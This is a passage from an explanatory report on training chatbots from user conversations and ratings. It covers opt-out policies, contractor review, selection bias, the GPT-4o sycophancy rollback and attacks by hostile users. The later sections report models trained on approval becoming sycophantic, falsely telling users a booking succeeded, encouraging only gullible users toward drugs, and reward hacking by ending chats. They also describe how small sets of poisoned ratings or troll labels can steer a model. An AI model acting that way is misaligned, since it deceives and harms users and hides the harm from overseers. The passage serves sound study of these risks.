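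Later research broadly agrees that real data prevent collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* cites a 2025 proof that any fixed share of real data keeps the model within a limited distance of the original distribution. That distance can still be large, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses that the share has to be high enough. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes evidence that collapse cuts off rare cases instead of weakening everything equally, and that a model can remain fluent while its factual accuracy declines. A developer who checks only fluency could therefore miss the collapse.

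Training a chatbot on its own replies need not cause collapse. On-policy data, which the model generates itself, helped to limit forgetting. In those cases, a score, a correct answer or a user's complaint provided outside information about which text to learn from. Collapse is a greater danger when a developer trains a model to imitate logged replies without such information.

Keeping all the old data also has a drawback when the right answers change. Hardt shows that a model corrects its errors much more slowly if every round's data go into one growing pool. Suppose each round adds 10% real data and 90% synthetic data, and the pool starts at the size of one round's additions. Halving an initial error would take about 1,500 rounds, compared with seven if the model trained on only new real data and the latest model's text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided this problem because their original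 data were correct and stayed correct. For a chatbot whose users and facts keep changing, a developer would do better to limit how much old model-written text stays in the pool and to use replay for the human-written examples that are still right.

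## Whose conversations and ratings reach the training data?

A chatbot's training data over-represent people who use it often, leave data sharing switched on, write the kind of conversation that filters keep, and like rating answers. Let *q*(*g*) be the share of all conversations that come from group *g*, *a*(*g*) the fraction of those whose account settings allow training, *f*(*g*) the fraction of the remainder that pass the filters, and *r*(*g*) the fraction of what is then left that get a rating. The group's share of the rated training examples is proportional to

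*q*(*g*) × *a*(*g*) × *f*(*g*) × *r*(*g*).

Suppose programmers and people with health questions each send half of a chatbot's conversations. People may be warier of sharing a diagnosis than a bug report, and a filter for personal details will probably discard more medical conversations. With some invented but plausible rates, 100,000 conversations would shrink like this:

| | Programmers | People with health questions |
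|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Settings allow training | 45,000 (90%) | 30,000 (60%) |
| Pass the filters | 36,000 (80%) | 15,000 (50%) |
| Get a rating | 720 (2%) | 150 (1%) |

Programmers supply 83% of the rated examples, although no single selection stage favours them by more than a factor of two. A developer could spot the imbalance by comparing the rated examples with the full log, but not by comparing them with last month's rated examples, which went through the same stages.

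Some filters remove a group completely. RLHI kept only English conversations, for example, so *f* was zero for anyone who wrote in Spanish. People who don't use the chatbot are not in the table, even if the developer hopes to attract them next year.

### Account types and settings

Companies can train on most consumer conversations unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for free and paid personal ChatGPT accounts, and opting out applies only to new conversations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when the Keep Activity setting is on, Google can train on a user's chats and have people review some of them. In 2025, an earlier version of this setting was on by default for adults and off for under-18s.

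According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the rule is different for Claude's consumer plans, where the company trains on chats and coding sessions if the user chooses to allow it. Anthropic introduced this policy in October 2025.

Meta's rules depend on the product and the country. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta can use the queries that Muse users send to its models unless users turn this off. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would also train on Europeans' conversations with its older chatbot, Meta AI. According to Comparitech, a consumer technology site, only people in the UK, the European Economic Area and Brazil can submit a formal objection.

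| Company | Consumer chats | What can still reach training after an opt-out | Business and API use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used by default | Whole conversations that the user rates | Not used unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Used if the user allows it | Whole conversations that the user rates, and chats flagged for safety review | Separate commercial terms |
| Google | Used while Keep Activity is on | Feedback and up to 24 hours of recent chats | Paid API not used; free API used outside Europe |
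| Meta | Used by default in Muse | Other people's posts that mention the user | Llama API not used, according to Meta at its 2025 launch |

An API lets developers send requests to a model from their own software. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google could use requests to the free version to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them. Google couldn't do this with requests to the paid version, and later terms kept that exemption. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had the same protection even when they used the free version, and apps offered to users there had to use the paid version. Google's API training data would therefore have come mostly from students, hobbyists and prototypes outside those countries, and very little from finished commercial products.

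Business exemptions have a similar effect on chat logs. If a freelance programmer uses Claude Code through a personal account and allows training, Anthropic can train on those sessions. A bank's programmers may do much harder work with the same tool, but their commercial terms exempt their sessions from training. A developer that sells mainly to companies but retrains on consumer conversations is therefore not learning from its main customers.

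The default sharing setting probably affects who is in the data as well as how much data there is. Suppose one user in ten changes it. If sharing is on by default, the log covers 90% of users and misses the most cautious. If it is off, the log covers only the 10% who volunteered, and they may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Leaving sharing off by default gives people more control, but the data would need more correction.

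Users who opt out can also lose some features. Google offers Gemini Spark, an experimental agent that works through a remote browser and computer, only while Keep Activity is on. Turning the setting off also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, which includes the user's email and files. Google's training data should therefore over-represent people who use Gemini as an agent.

Ratings are the main exception to an opt-out. If a ChatGPT user has turned training off and then clicks thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from the user's identity. The data therefore include some conversations from people who opted out, but only those they liked or disliked enough to rate.

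### Project Lily

Users don't supply all the ratings. On 14 September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). Leaked documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop describing itself as if it were human.

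Under this arrangement, contractors judge the replies to users' requests. They can follow a written standard and mark down flattery that the user enjoyed. But they rarely find out whether the advice worked, and the tastes of a few hundred people could influence the replies that more than 900 million users receive.

The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The summary should help a contractor decide whether a reply suits that person, but it also makes the person easier to recognise.

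OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. It uses a model called Privacy Filter, which OpenAI says can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Even if a filter removed every name and address, neighbours could still recognise a user who mentions being the only vet on a small island.

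404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI states in its current help pages that authorised staff and service providers may view users' content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. They may also view it to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters, even if the user has opted out.

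A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have people review user conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it does this for users who allow training, after removing account identifiers. Google discloses human review in its privacy notice and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them from their history.

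### The legal question in Europe

European law requires companies to tell people how they will use their personal data, and the dispute over Project Lily is partly about whether OpenAI did so. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The court ruled that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation, rather than a later recipient, can identify them. OpenAI can link a conversation to an account, so on this reading it must tell users about the contractors even if no contractor could identify them.

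This is a persuasive reading, but the ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. A court or regulator would still have to decide whether OpenAI's privacy policy and help pages told users enough. A company can also tell users how it uses their chats without asking for their consent. Google, for example, relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using European users' chats to improve its models, which doesn't require consent, although people may have a right to object.

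Regulators are stricter about messages that other people wrote. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train on data from users' private messages, obtained through agents and similar tools. The companies dropped the plans after the Commission told them that this would breach the EU's main data protection law. The Commission was concerned about people who email someone without knowing that the recipient's agent can read their messages. The statement is about email and direct messages, and doesn't prohibit training on what people type to a chatbot.

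According to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), the company may train on messages that people choose to share with its AI features. If Ben asks Meta AI to help him answer a message from Ana, Ana's words could become training data because of Ben's choice.

The Irish regulator has also told companies not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health records, unless they fully comply with the law. These limits protect people but leave gaps in the data. An agent that handles email would have no real inboxes to learn from, so its developer would need to create fake ones or pay volunteers for theirs.

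### Lee Luda

In December 2020 the South Korean startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It was an early case of a chatbot built from private messages without proper consent. The company also ran Science of Love, an app that analysed people's messages to a partner and estimated how the partner felt about them. Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users of its apps to develop Luda.

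Users soon reported that Luda made hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people, and that some replies contained what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021, about three weeks after launch. That April, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. Scatter Lab's privacy policy had mentioned developing new services, but the commission decided that people hadn't agreed to let the company build a chatbot from their messages just by logging in to an app about relationships. The partners they had exchanged those messages with hadn't consented either.

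Luda leaked personal details more directly than most current chatbots would. It chose its replies from a database of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, so a name that Scatter Lab had failed to remove could appear exactly as someone had typed it. A model that generates new text has to memorise a detail before it can repeat it. Leaks of this kind are less common but harder to detect in advance.

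The messages were also a narrow sample. They came from people worried enough about a relationship to upload their private conversations, and Scatter Lab took the replies from one sex and age group. This was partly deliberate, because the company wanted Luda to sound like a young woman chatting with a friend. The same data would have been a poor basis for a general assistant, even with billions of messages.

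### Correcting unbalanced ratings

Suppose heavy users make up 10% of a chatbot's users but give 80% of its ratings. They prefer long answers 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers them 30% of the time. The share of ratings that favour long answers is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%,

but the average across users is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%.

A developer who trains on the raw ratings will make answers longer, although most users want them shorter.

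The weighting method for covariate shift corrects this. Each rating from a heavy user gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and each rating from anyone else gets 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. With 1,000 ratings, the 800 from heavy users count as 100 and the other 200 count as 900, which brings the result back to 35%.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because it now depends mostly on 200 ratings. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted ratings that would be about as informative:

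(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5²) ≈ 246.

The random error is about twice that of 1,000 ratings from a representative group of users, so the developer would need more than 4,000 of the unbalanced ratings to make up for it. Asking randomly chosen users for a rating would often be better, though some will ignore the question.

The developer also has to decide whom the model should represent. Weighting by user gives everyone an equal say, so people who have barely started using the chatbot have more influence than they would under weighting by message. Weighting by message matches the query distribution, which is the natural aim for someone worried about distributional shift. If heavy users send half of all messages, the average preference per message is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, a narrow majority for long answers. Neither average describes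 what either group wants, so a model that could tell the two groups apart would do better than one that used the same length for everybody.

Weights can't replace people who are missing. Suppose a quarter of the lighter users ask mainly about illness and prefer long answers 60% of the time, while the rest prefer them 20% of the time. The average for lighter users is still 30%. If everyone in that quarter turns training off and never rates an answer, the remaining lighter users' ratings show a preference of 20%, and the weighted result is

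0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%.

The developer would overestimate how unpopular long answers are, and the people who asked about illness would get shorter answers than they wanted.

If the developer knows how many people are missing, it can at least calculate how wrong the estimate might be. The missing quarter is 22.5% of all users. If none of them preferred long answers, the true figure would be 21.5%, and if all of them always did, it would be 44%. This range is wide, but it rules out the 70% in the raw ratings.

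A privacy breach can therefore make a model worse as well as harm the people whose secrets it exposes. If news about contractors leads people with medical or legal problems to opt out, later versions will learn less about those subjects. How much this matters depends on how well a model's skills carry over between groups. The LENS experiment found huge losses between user groups, but that result is doubtful. A developer that doesn't want to rely on skills carrying over can recruit people from the missing groups, explain how it will use their conversations and pay them.

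### Training on ratings from a comparison site

Some developers also train on visitors' ratings from Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much such data help on prompts like the Arena's. They trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with different proportions of Arena data, then had an AI judge compare each version's answers with a rival model's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

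With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of the comparisons. It won 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the training mixture, and 49.9% at 70%. So the model got much better at answering the kind of prompt that Arena visitors write, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly.

Part of that gain may be useful elsewhere, since MMLU doesn't measure how well a model writes or follows instructions. A fairer test would have used prompts from a different group of users and asked those users to judge the answers. The AI judge is another limitation, because a model can learn to score well with such a judge without pleasing the site's visitors.

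Access to the Arena's data was very unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights received a combined 29.7%. A company with a large share could adapt its models to the visitors' tastes and rise in the rankings, even if its own customers wanted something different.

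## What goes wrong when users' approval is the target?

Even if every user rated every reply, the ratings would measure whether users liked the replies, not whether the replies helped them. A model trained to earn good ratings can therefore become sycophantic. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025, and thinks that training on users' ratings was probably one of several causes.

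### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had released five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in about a year. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the model's training separately and then combines them in a single model. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal was apparently new, although OpenAI's first account mentions that the company already used such ratings to shape its models.

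OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic. Together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Fresher data, the main promised benefit of frequent retraining, was another possible cause. Neither account compares models trained with and without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

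Changes can pass their tests separately and fail together. Suppose the main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70. The new signal from users' ratings adds 0.06 to the flattering answer's score, and a change to memory adds another 0.06. The candid answer still leads by 0.04 with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 and training starts to favour it.

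The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI launched the model despite a few testers' unease because users had responded well. Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this decision the biggest mistake.

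The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

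The fault had become more serious because users' requests had changed. OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Flattering someone about a plan to cut off their family can do lasting harm, while flattery about a cover letter is mostly annoying. OpenAI tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but it had no release test for whether a model would simply side with someone describing a quarrel.

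OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and publish the known limitations of each update.

### Why people approve of answers that don't help them

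People usually rate a reply within seconds, before acting on it. They also can't see many of its errors, since someone who asks a chatbot to check a contract may be unable to check it themselves. And people like being agreed with, whether or not they are right.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people respond when an AI agrees with them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read an AI's reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers on a seven-point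 scale were when the AI took their side.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so most of them don't seem to have noticed the flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people in the version of the paper published in *Science*. The flattering replies distorted people's judgement about equally whether they believed a person or an AI had written them.

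A reward model trained on a million ratings would easily learn the difference in quality ratings between the sycophantic and critical chatbots, even though no single user would notice it. Judging by the paper's confidence interval, individual ratings of the live chats had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59% of the time.

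The harm is clearer in the imagined disputes than in the real ones. For the real disputes, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, but the critical chatbot condemned them whatever they had done. The experiments also compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot, so they don't show how flattery compares with honest advice.

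Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary chatbot for comparison. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, three sets of instructions and also tested it without any. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. It also had to stay respectful. The researchers first tested all four versions on standard benchmarks:

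| Version | Accuracy after a user pushed back | Replies that validated the user | Disputes where it backed both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 50.1% | 19.4% |
| No added instructions | 59.6% | 78.4% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 94.3% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 94.3% | 62.7% |

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference, but it suggests that people punish candour more than they reward extra flattery. If so, training on approval would mainly stop a model from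 becoming more candid. It would do little to stop a model from becoming more sycophantic, since people didn't rate the sycophantic versions lower than the ordinary one.

Tone may explain part of the result, because the instructions changed how the chatbot spoke as well as how often it agreed, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the two effects. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one.

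In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A reward signal based on everyone's choices would push a shared model towards flattering all of them, including the almost half who preferred a different AI.

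*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from Claude users, looking for conversations that could disempower people in ways they would regret. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings don't show whether users were mistaken about their own interests or really wanted to hand over a decision.

### Training on simulated approval

Researchers had warned about this kind of training before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. In each round, a model talked to the simulated users, received the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings. At the start, the models had normal safety training and behaved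 well in nearly all the test situations.

Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to do serious harm. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users resembled therapy clients who wanted to return to drugs or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.

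Not all users would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% did. Each conversation came with a short description of the user, which for this 2% included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Training on users' approval would favour a model that gives harmful encouragement only to the users who respond well to it. Suppose sensible advice earns +1 from 98% of users and −1 from the susceptible 2%, and harmful encouragement earns the reverse. A model that always gives sensible advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that encourages everybody averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers averages 1. The developer would see average approval rise by only 0.04,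 with no sign that the model had begun to harm one user in 50.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead began talking users out of booking, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour, particularly when only 2% of users were affected.

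The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and used models that are very small by current standards. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't show how often this would happen with real people. None of the later studies discussed here looked for a susceptible minority among a deployed chatbot's users. Memory could make such users easier to identify, because it gives a model personal descriptions like those provided for the simulated clients.

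### Training on real approval

Meta has tested how the weight given to user approval in training affects a live chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which Meta AI replies users would mark with a heart emoji, and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

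| Weight for hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Replies with "bye" per 100,000 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 720 | None |
| 0.1 | 110 | 2,000 | −4% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 2,800 | −16% |

At the highest weight, hearts rose 28%, which amounts to 28 more hearts and about 2,080 more goodbyes in every 100,000 replies. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model had learned to end chats. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts were also more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

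Less visibly, the reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users have few ways to check whether a reply is good.

These changes are much milder than the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' simulations. That may be because Meta's model also had to score well on helpfulness and safety, or because real users are less easily exploited than simulated ones. The averages could also hide harm to a small group of users.

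### Limiting the weight of approval

Han and colleagues preferred the weight of 0.1, which produced no obvious reward hacking and reduced helpfulness only slightly. A low weight is the simplest remedy, but the right value depends on everything else in the reward. In the example of the candid and flattering answers, a bonus of 0.06 was harmless until a second change added to it. A developer would therefore have to retest the weight whenever another part of the training changed.

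A minimum standard is more robust. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. If the developer rejected any answer that scored below 0.75 on the main signal, the flattering answer, at 0.70, would lose however much users liked it. Approval would then only decide between answers that met that minimum. This still depends on a reliable main signal, and *Who's in Charge?* found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

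The team behind Meta's AI characters went further and kept users' reactions out of reinforcement learning altogether. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and rarely reward an early clarifying question even if it leads to a better answer. The team now uses predicted reactions only as a secondary score when selecting examples for fine-tuning.

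An unusually high score from a reward model can be a sign of reward hacking, so Meta also limits how far a new version can move towards what any reward model favours. Before Meta released the one version that failed to raise engagement, a reward model trained on user traffic rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but another trained on conversations with internal testers did so only 43.7% of the time. Meta now treats a large gap between the two as a warning, and aims to keep a new version's win rate below 65%.

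### Waiting for better evidence

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. People can judge advice better after a few months, but by then the result partly reflects luck, and the rating comes too late to guide weekly retraining. A developer could still use a modest number of delayed ratings to find out which immediate signals predict lasting benefit.

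Continued use is easier to measure than lasting benefit, but it is a poor substitute. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the chatbot that had flattered them. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A developer who rewarded retention instead of hearts might therefore encourage much the same behaviour.

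For some tasks, a developer can measure the outcome without asking the user. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, checking the booking system for a ticket would have removed the reward for lying. The quality of writing is harder to measure, but it can be done. Naveed and Fain had 198 other people write two emails, get feedback from one of the four chatbots and revise their drafts. An AI grader that didn't know which chatbot each person had used found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. A reward based on that outcome would not have penalised candour, though it wouldn't have discouraged flattery either. Advice about a marriage may have no outcome that a developer could measure or should try to collect.

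### Testing for sycophancy directly

A separate test can catch sycophancy that users' ratings reward, but only if the test measures more than one kind. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic chatbots validated users equally often, but the stronger one was far more likely to back both sides of a dispute and to abandon correct answers. A developer who measured only validation would have thought the two were equally sycophantic.

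Testing a model on both sides of a quarrel is especially useful for personal advice, because nobody has to decide who was right. The developer describes the same quarrel once from each person's point of view. If the model tells both people that they did nothing wrong, it is probably siding with whoever is asking. A developer could build such pairs from recent requests, so that the test covers new kinds of problems as people bring them.

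Such tests should also include different kinds of users, because a model that flatters only users who seem dependent on it could pass a test written in the voice of a confident stranger. A developer could check for this by asking the same question while varying what the model's memory contains about the user.

### Do real users expose cheating?

According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, real users expose a model's attempts at reward hacking, so each attempt "becomes a bug report". The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument, because OpenAI's tests missed the problem but it became clear within days of the model's wide use. Some people do notice flattery and object to it. Cheng and colleagues mention a public backlash, and *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, quotes users who no longer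 trusted its praise, although others said its validation had helped them.

But the users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the model, which was why OpenAI released it. A programmer usually finds out when a chatbot's code doesn't work, but someone told by a chatbot that they were right to stop speaking to their sister may never realize there is a problem to report.

Faster retraining could make this worse. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring after the rollout to be sure the update was a mistake. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, OpenAI would have released nine more versions in that time, each trained partly on the reactions of people who enjoyed the flattery.

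## What can hostile users do to a model that learns from them?

Some users try to make a chatbot worse on purpose, unlike the people who simply enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery. In experiments with small models, a few hundred misleading ratings made a model write insecure code or lean towards a false claim. The same attack may or may not work on a large commercial chatbot, because its developer can limit, filter and test what it learns from.

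Hostile users pose at least three threats. A crowd can bombard a chatbot with abuse in the hope that it will copy them. Many unconnected users can reward answers to requests that the model should have refused, often without any plan. A few people can plan a data poisoning attack, planting examples in the training data to change what the model learns.

### What is known about Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages, and BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft deactivated the chatbot within a day. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

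It's unclear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as proof that users can corrupt a model by talking to it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users got some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Tay composed others itself. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but didn't disclose what the vulnerability was.

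According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", making the experience more personal. That description fits a chatbot that stores notes about each user equally as well as one that is retrained on its conversations. Tay shows that a crowd can quickly make a public chatbot say terrible things, but it is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer retrains a model on hostile conversations.

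### Helpers and trolls

Meta collected better evidence with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that Meta would train the model on large batches of conversations instead of updating it during use, which left time to clean the data first.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that standard, 26% of the 227,637 conversations they analysed were adversarial. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 0.6% in the rest.

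Users' ratings were informative but unreliable. Crowdworkers approved of 90% of the replies that users had liked, 83% of those that nobody had rated, and about half of those that users had disliked. Some of the dislikes may have been malicious, but users and crowdworkers can also honestly disagree.

The log was still useful once Meta had paid crowdworkers to check part of it. Xu and colleagues combined the crowdworkers' judgements with users' ratings to train a reward model, then used it to retrain the chatbot. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%.

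Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for ways to discount trolls automatically. They simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and trained a small classifier on 200 of these labels. In the main test, half the users were honest and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and checked where its predictions disagreed with users' labels on the rest. They then removed the suspicious examples, every example from users whose labels disagreed with the model too often, or both.

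| Filter | Error with ordinary trolls | Error when trolls mark only unsafe text as safe | Error with honest users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 4% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 31% | 5% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% | 6% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% | 5% |
| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Combining the two filters worked best against ordinary trolls, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. The filters failed against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the filters could not detect that the trolls' labels were wrong. A planned attack on an obscure subject could succeed for the same reason, since few honest users would rate answers about it.

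Ju and colleagues tested a single round of training. They point out that over repeated rounds, errors could compound or the model could correct itself.

### What an ordinary user controls

An attacker who can edit the training data can pair any request with any answer. An ordinary user can choose the request and the rating, but the model writes the answer. To teach a chatbot a false claim, the user must get it to make that claim and then rate the answer highly.

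This protects a model against rewards for anything it never says. But if 10,000 people make a dangerous request that a chatbot refuses 99% of the time, it will give about 100 harmful answers. If users like those answers and dislike the refusals, every rating favours compliance. These users don't need to know about one another, and some may sincerely think the refusals are wrong. Correcting a few such labels greatly improved WildReward's scoring of refusals, so developers can probably counter much of this by checking the ratings.

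Some training methods give users more influence by also training the model on what the user writes next. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could exploit their method to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time. The method cannot distinguish an honest correction from a malicious one.

### Poisoning through ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm someone could do with only requests and ratings. In the revised version of the paper, they mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, a seven-billion-parameter model, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset. One person could give 200 ratings in under two hours.

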